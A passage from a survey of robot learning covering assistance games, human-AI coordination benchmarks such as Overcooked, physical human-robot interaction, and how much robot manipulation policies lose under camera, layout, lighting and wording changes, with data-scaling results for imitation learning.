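An earlier method by Wilson and colleagues needed about 15 comparisons for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. For the grid and the pole, a program simulated the person, making errors according to the rule with the limit δ, so these numbers measure how fast the method can learn rather than how well people can teach it.

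The experiments with the simulated person also varied how competent the learner assumed the person to be. When the learner underestimated the person's competence, the simulated person made more mistakes, whatever its true competence. This happened because a learner that gives too little weight to good answers improves slowly and keeps showing poor behaviours, which are harder to rank.

Akrour and colleagues point out that several users might give feedback during one run. But the program has a single set of weights, so it can only treat disagreement between users as an error. If one user is hurried and the other cautious, the robot may end up with a compromise that neither wants.

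### Assistance games

A person who only compares behaviours cannot show the robot anything new. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting in which both act, now usually called an assistance game. It works as follows:

- The person and the robot are in the same state s and each choose an action, aᴴ and aᴿ.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
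- Only the person knows θ, which stands for what the person wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ.
- Both see the state and each other's actions, and the robot updates its probabilities as they go on.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's reward and may then adopt it as its own. In an assistance game, a robot that watches someone make coffee learns that the person wants coffee and aims for the person to get some. The person and the robot share this reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

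The researchers illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects the person to ignore it learns only that θ is below 0.5. It therefore uses the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 afterwards.

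Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a grid with several rewarding areas. A simulated demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot inferred the reward using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then started from a random square and acted alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A demonstrator who chose the path to teach the robot also visited the other rewarding area.

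The teaching demonstrator chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the path contains, φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with the wishes θ, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones, with either 3 or 10 features. In a kitchen, this would mean showing the robot the second-best place for a cup as well as the best, so that it knows what to do when the shelf is full.

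The result also depended on how rational the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and an assumption between random and perfect behaviour worked best. If the robot treated the person's behaviour as random, it learned nothing from the path. If it assumed perfect behaviour, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that led to the same path.

This demonstrator knew exactly how the robot learned, which few people do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best solutions assume the person and the robot can agree on a strategy beforehand, which real users and robots cannot do. They suggest that the solutions could still help train people to teach robots.

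### An assistant that has not seen the plan

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one where the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, set in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it doesn't see the blueprint. Both gain a point for every correct block and lose a point for every wrong one.

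A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so doing nothing scored better. Even after several changes to the method, the assistant built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to act on it from a very noisy score.

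AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. Its neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these estimates to simulate the consequences of possible actions, much as a chess program looks ahead. The network also learns to suggest actions and to estimate how promising a situation is. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, this assistant built 27% of the house.

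The researchers then compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what the person would do next and did it if its confidence was above a threshold. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. All three worked with a more realistic simulated person on houses outside the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
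| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage because the recordings of the human assistant came from only nine building sessions. With thousands of sessions, an imitating assistant might do much better.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections particularly impressed them. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

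This is a successful transfer to new partners, since the assistant had trained only with a simulated person. The assistant also worked on houses it had not seen. But the building world and its rules stayed the same, and the new houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Training in a real kitchen would also lack a score that counts every correct and incorrect action.

### Cooking with a stranger

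Overcooked, the cooking game that Urgun used to test rewards, has become the most common test of how well an agent works with a new partner. In the version from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In some of the five kitchens, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one, neither can finish a soup alone.

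The researchers trained agents in three ways. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself. In population-based training, it practises with a group of agents, and the worst are regularly replaced with altered copies of the best. In the third method, it practises with a simulated person. To build the simulated person, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used about half of them for behaviour cloning.

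The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with their own kind, but their scores fell sharply when they cooked with another simulated person, built from the remaining recordings. The agent that had practised with a simulated person did much better. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with a simulated person again did better than the others in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

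The agents' habits help explain the difference. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the upper one. When a person filled the lower pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the upper one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction for a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the two cooks collided until the person gave way.

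The gap was smaller with real people than with a simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the agent, for example by staying off the one route it kept taking. The joint score of person and agent therefore overstates how well the agent adapted to its partner.

Agents that practice against themselves have become very strong at Go and other competitive games, where a bad model of the other player does less harm. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent plans for the strongest opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent relies on its partner to make the best move and expects 8 points, but both get 1 when the partner makes another move.

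### Why a wrong model of the person misleads

A robot uses its model of a person to interpret what they have done and predict what they will do next. Suppose a man with a stiff shoulder always puts cups on the table because he can't reach the shelf. A robot that assumes people put things where they want them will infer that he prefers the table. It will then leave his cups there, although he would have liked help putting them on the shelf. If it keeps this belief, it will also leave the cups on the table for his wife.

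A wrong prediction can be worse than none. Suppose a robot and a person are making soup that needs one more onion and a dish. The team earns 20 points if they fetch different things and nothing if they fetch the same thing. The robot's model gives a 95% chance that the person will fetch the onion, so the robot goes for the dish and expects 19 points on average. But the person actually fetches the dish 70% of the time, so the robot averages only 6 points. It would have averaged 10 by tossing a coin. The more strongly a robot relies on such a prediction, the less likely it is to try the alternative.

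Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people for training their assistant. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning and were far too efficient, completing about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Three were trained by behaviour cloning and were too slow, partly because of compounding errors. The best three combined a cloned model with a search for useful actions, and one of these completed 44%. When they tested every assistant with all eight simulated people, the assistants trained with the combined models generally did best, and those trained with the very efficient builders did worst.

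A robot that relies completely on a model of its partner can run into trouble even when the model is fairly accurate. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program a model cloned from one group of players and had it cook with a model cloned from another group, and the program got stuck in loops. The same kind of program did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but no one has an exact model of a real person.

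The agent in Overcooked may do poorly with an unfamiliar partner because it has no experience of the situations that partner creates, rather than because it misjudges the person. Such a partner leaves onions and dishes in unusual places and stands where the agent's usual partner never stood. This would be the same distribution shift that is behind compounding error, except that it would come from the partner's actions instead of the agent's own mistakes. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely to be the full one, because their planning programs could compute a plan from any situation and had similar problems.

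Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *OvercookedV2* by adding situations that an unknown partner might create to the agent's training. They conclude that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they have not met such situations in training, and that the game is therefore not a suitable test of coordination. In their new version, which involves chance and gives the players different information, experience of every situation was not enough for good coordination.

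This makes a high score in the original game weaker evidence than it seems. An agent can score well without having learned to read its partner's intentions, as long as the partner does nothing that puts it in an unfamiliar situation. For a household robot, reading intentions and handling unfamiliar situations both matter.

### Practising with many partners

If agents fail because their partners' habits are unfamiliar, one remedy is to have them practise with many partners. In fictitious co-play, a widely used method, researchers train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save early and half-trained versions, which behave like less skilled partners. A new agent then learns to cook with all of them.

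The population-based agents of Carroll and colleagues had also trained with several partners, but it didn't help them much. Perhaps the partners were too alike, because the method kept replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones. Later methods therefore tried to make the partners differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on partners with different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of the four agents tested, only this one scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and comes from a single kitchen.

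An agent's practice partners can move in varied ways and still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person decides to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had tried to maximise the same score, so none had ever insisted on tomatoes. The paper proposes adding practice partners with preferences that the official score does not reward.

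Most Overcooked results cannot reveal this problem. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that the five original kitchens have only onions and a single recipe. The agent therefore already knows what its partner wants, though it still has to work out where the partner is going. Success there is evidence that an agent can adapt to another person's habits, but little evidence that it can learn their wishes.

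The varied practice partners also have to include some who are similar to the new partner. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns to sort its practice partners by strategy, then identifies a new partner's strategy during play. Its developers write that it can truly generalise only to partners who behave like those in the training data. Human partners also acted at a pace unlike that of its practice partners. The game allows ten actions a second, but people usually make three or four, so the developers had to slow the agent down for tests with people.

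### Practising in many kitchens

All these agents learned to cook in the kitchen where they were later tested. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of working together. Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) tried something similar in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, and their agents did poorly with new partners in new kitchens. But Jha, Carvalho and colleagues say in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) that this training could include kitchens where no team could make soup.

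Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, all solvable. Their agent practised only with itself, in a new kitchen each time. They first tested this method in a simple game in which two agents have to go to different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents settle on a convention, such as "I go up and you go down", and fail with a partner who has settled on the opposite one. Agents trained by fictitious co-play coped better with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Agents that had practised with randomly placed squares scored 0.93 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

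In Overcooked, people achieved more with this agent than with agents that had practised with many partners in a single kitchen. They also rated it as more cooperative than any other agent tested. Varying the kitchen improved cooperation with new partners even though the agent had practised only with itself.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a limit to this. In their foraging game, two agents get a reward only if they meet at the same one of two goals. They compared four kinds of training:

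| Training | Practice partners | Practice layouts | Performance with goals in new places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | Itself | One | Failed |
| Fictitious co-play | Many | One | Failed |
| Cross-environment cooperation | Itself | Many | Good with a familiar partner, about half as good as the best method with a new one |
| Cross-environment co-play | Many | Many | Best with a new partner |

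A convention such as "meet at the upper goal" may explain why varied layouts were not enough. It works wherever the goals are, so the agent has no reason to abandon it until it practices with a partner who prefers the lower goal. Shortcuts likewise persist when they keep working across all the variation in training.

Combining both kinds of variety is difficult, and Jha and colleagues had little success with it. Zhang and colleagues later added a second training task, predicting the next state of the game. To do this well, the agent must anticipate both its partner's next move and what happens in the kitchen. Agents trained without this task did clearly worse with new partners.

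Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people cook with six kinds of agent in two of the classic kitchens. The agent that had practised with many partners in many kitchens achieved the highest scores, and people found it the most adaptable. It had never practised in those two kitchens, while four of the other agents had trained in them. Zhang's team also tested agents without people in 100 newly generated kitchens. The agents that had trained in only one kitchen failed, and the agent that had practised with many partners did better than the one that had practised only with itself.

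These results are good evidence that varied practice helps, but the new kitchens differed little from the classic ones. Jha and colleagues' generator takes its walls from the five classic kitchens, moves the pots, onions and dishes around, and rotates the result. The agent that cooked with people in a classic kitchen had therefore probably practised in kitchens with very similar walls. The rules were also the same in every kitchen, whereas a new kitchen in a real home may have a different stove and a different person who wants something other than onion soup.

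### When the partners are in physical contact

Simulated partners are less useful when a person and a robot hold on to each other, because the simulation would have to include the forces between two bodies. Ikemoto, Ben Amor and colleagues (2012), in *Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, therefore had a robot learn directly with people. The robot, CB2, is 130 centimetres tall, weighs about 33 kilograms and has soft joints driven by air pressure. A person took it by the hands and helped it stand up, which it could not do alone.

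The robot moved through three target postures and had to learn only when to switch from one to the next. The right moment depends on the helper's build and skill. After each attempt, the person judged whether it had gone well. The program kept the last ten attempts, replacing failures with successes where possible. It summarised the robot's 52 joint angles in two numbers and learned which combinations of those numbers belonged to which target posture.

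Five people each went through three rounds. In the middle round the robot switched postures at fixed times and didn't learn, so only the person could adapt. In the last round it learned again from scratch. Ikemoto and colleagues measured how jerky the robot's movements were.

| Round | Did the robot learn? | People whose attempts became significantly smoother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | 3 of 5 |
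| Second | No | 1 of 5 |
| Third | Yes, from scratch | 5 of 5 |

To check whether practice alone explained the improvement, the researchers also had everyone do three rounds without robot learning. Only one person improved significantly in the first of these rounds and one in the third, so the robot's learning mattered. But the robot had forgotten everything before the last round of the main experiment, so people's familiarity with it probably explains why that round was more successful than the first.

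An earlier study, *Physical Interaction Learning* by Ikemoto, Ben Amor and colleagues, compared an expert from the research team with a beginner. The robot's movements became smoother with both, though the change in its path was easier to see with the expert. Neither study tested whether what the robot had learned with one person worked with another. The right timing depends on the helper, so it may well transfer poorly.

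In a small trial of assisted walking, one person held the robot's hands while it stepped from one leg to the other, and its movements again became smoother with learning. But when the person walked much faster or slower, the robot often failed to match the pace. Its program used only the robot's posture to choose the next step, so it reacted too late to the change. Ikemoto and colleagues suggest also using the pressure sensors under the robot's skin, which could register the person's pull before it changes the robot's posture.

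## How much performance is lost in new environments?

How much a policy's performance drops in a new environment depends mainly on what has changed. In simulation, new lighting often lowers a good model's success rate by about ten percentage points or less, while a moved camera or a different starting pose for the robot arm often lowers it by more than 30. When several things change at once, most models fail nearly every time.

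To produce these figures, experimenters generally train a policy on demonstrations from unchanged scenes and measure how often it succeeds there. They then change only one factor, such as the colour of the table, and measure the success rate again. This change is called a perturbation, and the loss is the difference between the two success rates.

A loss in performance can be measured in percentage points or as a share of the original success rate, and the two measures can give very different impressions. *More Than Picturing the Future* (2026) reports tests of a real robot on tasks such as picking up a red cup. When the researchers laid coloured paper over the work surface, the success rate of a model called LaST₀ fell from 60.8% to 6.7%, and that of their own model fell from 90.8% to 37.5%. LaST₀ lost 54 points and the researchers' model lost 53, but those losses were 89% and 59% of their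 original success rates.

Measuring the loss in percentage points can make a model with a low starting rate look robust, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time cannot lose 54 points. Relative loss avoids this but becomes erratic when the starting rate is near zero, since a fall from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% loss.

### Two models on 28 tasks

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two. The tasks range from lifting a cube to putting a cap on a pen. One model was ACT, the action-chunking network that Zhao, Kumar and colleagues developed for their two-armed robot, modified here to also take the instruction as input. The other was π0.5, the larger of the two vision-language-action models that Emukpere and colleagues tested on grasping.

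Both models trained on 100 demonstrations per task, without perturbations. The demonstrations came from motion-planning programs with access to the exact state of the simulation, so they lack the pauses and detours of a human teacher. The results may therefore differ for skills learned from people.

Of the 19 perturbations, 11 alter what the cameras show (colours, textures, lighting, extra objects or the camera's position), four alter the instruction, three change the size or starting position of objects, and one applies all these changes at once. Each model attempted every task 200 times under each condition, so a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

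| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success without perturbation | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Loss from changed appearance, in points | 28.6 | 29.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Loss from a paraphrased instruction, in points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Loss from moved objects, relative | 21.8% | 40.9% | 12.9% | 51.4% |

The rows use different units, although Morgan and colleagues write all the losses with a percent sign. For the two-armed π0.5 with a paraphrased instruction, they give both a loss of 24.0% and a relative loss of 63.6%, so the 24.0% must be in percentage points. That is more than the model's average success rate of 12.6%, which is possible only because the averaged losses leave out tasks where the model succeeded less than 10% of the time. The figures for appearance are probably in percentage points too, since they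 belong to the same set of averages. Morgan and colleagues describe the losses from physical changes as relative.

π0.5 lost much less than ACT when the appearance changed. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on web images and its larger image network, which has about 400 million parameters compared with 11 million for ACT. But π0.5 also started lower and had fewer successes to lose. It may have needed more training as well. Going by the published settings, it processed about 2 million training examples for one arm and 1 million for two, while ACT processed about 33 million and 59 million. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that the different training setups may have contributed to the gap in starting rates.

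Moved objects were a serious problem for both models, especially with two arms. For the two-armed π0.5, the loss was 51.4% when objects were moved, but only 4.1% on average over all three physical changes. The average is much smaller because larger objects, another of the changes, are often easier to handle (a bigger banana is easier to scoop up).

### Why ACT didn't mind the wording

ACT's success rate barely changed when the researchers paraphrased the instruction, deleted it, replaced it with random English words or gave the instruction for a different task. A robot that followed instructions would do the wrong task in the last case, or at least hesitate. Morgan and colleagues therefore suspect that ACT ignores the words. It can still succeed because a hammer and a nail on the table are enough to identify the task. This is a shortcut of the kind described earlier, and it makes the model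 look robust to changes in wording.

π0.5 did use the instruction. With two arms, it lost 63.6% of its successes after a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with the instruction for another task and 91.2% with random words. Losing most of its successes to another task's instruction is not necessarily a fault, since a robot that obeys such an instruction will fail the original task. The paraphrase is more worrying. It meant the same as the original, yet it did nearly as much damage as removing the instruction altogether.

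### Did the simulation predict real results?

Morgan and colleagues repeated five of the one-armed tasks on a real robot, with a new ACT model trained on 60 demonstrations per task. They ran each task 20 times under each of seven conditions, for 700 trials in total. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49) and were usually higher. On the fitted line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to a simulated one of about 58%.

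Relative losses in simulation and reality matched better. When the researchers divided each success rate by the rate without perturbation, the simulated and real results differed by an average of 12.3 points. The seven conditions did not include moved objects, a moved camera or a paraphrase, and the check did not include π0.5. It supports the simulated results for colour, lighting and object size, but not for the changes that caused some of the largest losses.

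### High scores on familiar tasks

Much of the other evidence comes from variations on LIBERO, the simulated tasks mentioned earlier, where many models succeed in over 95% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that this score is weak evidence of transfer because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved too little for a person to notice.

Zhou and colleagues made larger changes and tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. With objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and the other two never succeeded. In another test, the researchers moved the target object gradually farther from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm went to the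 bottle's usual place and grasped at the air.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered seven factors one at a time and tested ten models. The average losses, calculated from their results, were:

- camera position: 62 points;
- the arm's starting pose: 60 points;
- blur and other image noise: 40 points;
- object layout: 30 points;
- lighting: 30 points;
- wording of the instruction: 25 points;
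- background: 23 points.

The averages combine very different models. One important difference is whether the robot has a wrist camera as well as an external one. When the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, lost 37 points, while a version of it without the wrist camera lost 79. The wrist camera also helps in poor light. When the researchers blacked out the external camera's view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

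In *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), seven model configurations lost between 22 and 52 points when only the wording of the instructions changed. A paraphrase can be as slight as "retrieve the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", an example from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026). Much of the loss in *LIBERO-Para* came from using different words for the objects, and even simple synonyms lowered scores considerably. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm took a different path rather than making a mistake along the right one, so the new wording had apparently changed which task the model attempted.

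### New tasks and several changes at once

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models trained on LIBERO in 270 new scenarios, without further training. Some scenarios kept to LIBERO's types of task, layout and instruction, while others introduced new ones. Average success was 32.9% on the familiar types and 7.2% on the new ones, a loss of 25.7 percentage points, or 78%. π0.5 did much better than the rest, with 64.1% on the familiar types and 45.5% on the new ones. SimpleVLA-RL succeeded only 8.0% of the time overall, despite a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO itself.

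The low score on familiar types of task is surprising, because the models had nearly mastered LIBERO. The time limit may explain part of it. Each attempt could take at most 1.1 times as many steps as people needed on average, so a robot that would have succeeded with more time counted as a failure.

Xiao and colleagues also combined perturbations and measured what share of its normal performance each model kept. With two changes, to the arm's starting pose and the accuracy of its movements, the models kept 16.5% on average. They kept 8.5% with four changes and 2.9% with eight. The researchers chose combinations that had severely reduced the performance of two of the best models, so an ordinary new kitchen might be less difficult.

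Testing one factor at a time probably underestimates the loss in a real home, where many things differ at once. If two changes acted independently and each left 70% of the successes, together they would leave 49%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, and it consistently did worse than assuming independence would predict.

### Testing on real robots

Tests on real robots avoid the errors of simulation but are usually very small. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui et al., 2026) reports that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%, so a test of this size could easily miss a loss of 20 percentage points.

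Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials but covered only three tasks and three factors: the object's position (121 spots on a grid), the table height (three settings) and the camera position (three settings). Their method uses the results so far to predict how the robot will do in each remaining combination, then tests the one that should be most informative. When limited to 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than choosing combinations at random.

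### Which changes hurt most?

The table's examples from these tests show how large the losses can be, but they are not a ranking, because the tests used different tasks and changes of different sizes.

| What changed | Test | Model | Success before → after | Loss in points | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position | LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 59.7% | 37.4 | 39% |
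| Camera position | LIBERO-Plus | π0 | 94.2 → 15.8% | 78.4 | 83% |
| Arm's starting pose | LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 37.2% | 59.9 | 62% |
| Arm's starting pose | LIBERO-Plus | π0 | 94.2 → 6.6% | 87.6 | 93% |
| Object layout | LIBERO-Plus | π0 | 94.2 → 70.4% | 23.8 | 25% |
| Object positions | LIBERO-PRO | π0 | Over 90 → 0% | Over 90 | 100% |
| Object positions | Colosseum V2, two arms | π0.5 | Not comparable | – | 51% |
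| Wording | LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 81.5% | 15.6 | 16% |
| Wording | LIBERO-Para | VLA-Adapter | 98.2 → 46.3% | 51.9 | 53% |
| Lighting | LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 85.8% | 11.3 | 12% |
| Background | LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 92.4% | 4.7 | 5% |
| Background | Real robot | LaST₀ | 60.8 → 6.7% | 54.1 | 89% |
| Type of task | VLA-GAUGE | Average of 12 | 32.9 → 7.2% | 25.7 | 78% |
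| Eight factors at once | VLA-GAUGE | Average of 12 | – | – | 97% |

The LIBERO-Para figures for VLA-Adapter come from *CoBoVLA* (2026), which compares published results on that test.

Moving the camera, the arm or the objects usually lowers a policy's performance more than changing the colours or lighting. A new arm or object position causes losses because the robot has to move differently. Moving an external camera doesn't change the movement required, so a policy that fails after that change has tied its actions to where things appear in the image.

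Newer models do better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 84.6% for π0.5 across all the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The next table compares OpenVLA-OFT with two models from 2026, ABot-M0 and ΔWAM, using results from *RoboSeed* (2026) for ABot-M0 and *ΔWAM* (2026) for ΔWAM. OpenVLA-OFT's rates differ slightly from those above because Fei and colleagues filtered the scenes for the final version of the test.

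| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position | 56.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | – | 58.4% |
| Wording | 79.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

ΔWAM has almost overcome the problem of a new starting pose but still struggles with a moved camera and a new layout. Its results need some caution because the reported score across all seven factors is 87.8%, but the separate score for image noise is missing, and even a perfect one would bring the equally weighted average to only 84%.

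Changes in layout may be harder to handle than changes in the other factors. The model in *StellaVLA* (2026) receives a demonstration as extra input while it works. It scored 23.5 points higher than a similar model when the camera moved, but only 0.1 points higher in new layouts. The developers explain that in a new layout, the positions in the demonstration no longer match the scene.

Training on altered scenes also helps with some factors more than others. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

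### Where the tests disagree

When objects are in new positions, π0's success rate falls by 24 points in LIBERO-Plus and to zero in LIBERO-PRO. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Plus moves the target and adds other objects around it, whereas LIBERO-PRO swaps the objects' positions. A robot that goes to the usual spot may still find a target that has moved only slightly, but after a swap it will grasp the wrong object.

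The tests also give conflicting results about wording. In LIBERO-Plus, rewritten instructions caused the second-smallest average loss. But when Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed, so it probably seemed robust partly because it ignored the words, as ACT did. Good results with one kind of change don't guarantee good results with another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came only fourth on LIBERO-Para.

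Results from simulation and real robots conflict most clearly when the background changes. New textures lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than 5 points in LIBERO-Plus, while coloured paper on a real work surface lowered the scores of two other models by more than 50. The models and tasks differ, so it is unclear whether the simulated textures were too easy or the models on the real robot were unusually sensitive.

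Any ranking of factors also depends on how far the experimenters change each one, because a large change to a factor that usually matters little can reduce performance more than a small change to a sensitive one. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice as far away and swings it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, much more than a nudge to the tripod would. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, two of the best models kept between 14% and 89% of their normal performance when the arm started in a new pose, depending on the setting.

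### Recorded drives and actual driving

All these tests let the policy act. Researchers can also evaluate a driving policy with an open-loop test, which compares its predictions on recorded drives with what the human driver did. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next image still comes from the recording, which shows the car in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, so the next image shows where its own steering has taken it. Xiao and colleagues point out that open-loop tests miss how an early error affects everything that follows.

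In the Grand Theft Auto V experiment described earlier, the policy that predicted recorded actions better drove worse, so choosing between the two based on recordings would have meant picking the wrong one. More recently, Lee's drone also did well on recordings but completed no missions. In both cases, the problem appeared when the policy acted on its own, even without new weather, roads or trees.

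### Cooperative methods

Methods in which a person directs or corrects the robot seem to have no tests of this size. Lallée and colleagues measured success in only 20 trials, and Zhang and colleagues' test in 100 new kitchens involved no people.

The main obstacle is the person's time. Morgan and colleagues ran about 112,000 attempts for each model. At one minute per attempt, repeating them with a human partner would take nearly 1,900 hours. People also adapt to the robot and get tired, so the partner's behavior would change while the experimenter altered the lighting or moved the cup. Simulated partners would solve both problems, but the results would depend on how closely those partners behave like people.

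## Do larger datasets and practice after imitation remove the problem?

Larger datasets can prevent much of the drop in a robot's performance in a new home if the data cover many different places and the robot is doing tasks it has been taught. Practice after imitation mainly makes a robot faster and more reliable at the task it practises, and there is less evidence that it helps in new places.

### More places or more demonstrations?

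Plain behaviour cloning can work well in unfamiliar places if the demonstrations come from enough different places. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues taught a robot arm to pour water, put a computer mouse on its pad, fold a towel and unplug a charger. For each task, people with handheld grippers recorded demonstrations in 32 places, using a different object in each. The researchers trained a separate diffusion policy for each task and tested it 40 times across eight new places, with new objects.

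| Task | Success in new places with new objects |
| --- | --- |
| Pouring water | 85.0% |
| Placing the mouse | 92.5% |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% |
| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% |

The standard deviation between places was 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the task. With only five trials per place, chance alone would produce about that much variation, so there is little sign that some places were much harder than others.

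To find out what made the policies transfer, Lin and colleagues varied the amount and kind of data for the pouring and mouse tasks. Testers gave each attempt a score S between 0 and 1. If M is the number of training places, each with its own object, the distance from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − S = βM^α,

where β and α are constants fitted to the results and α is negative. Each doubling of the number of places therefore shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor.

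More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, the scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per place. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16. The policies handled new objects more easily than new places. After training with eight objects in one place, they scored above 0.8 with unseen objects there.

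These results come from more than 15,000 trials on real robots, far more than most studies run. They fit Xing and colleagues' finding that more varied demonstrations can stop a robot from relying on a shortcut.

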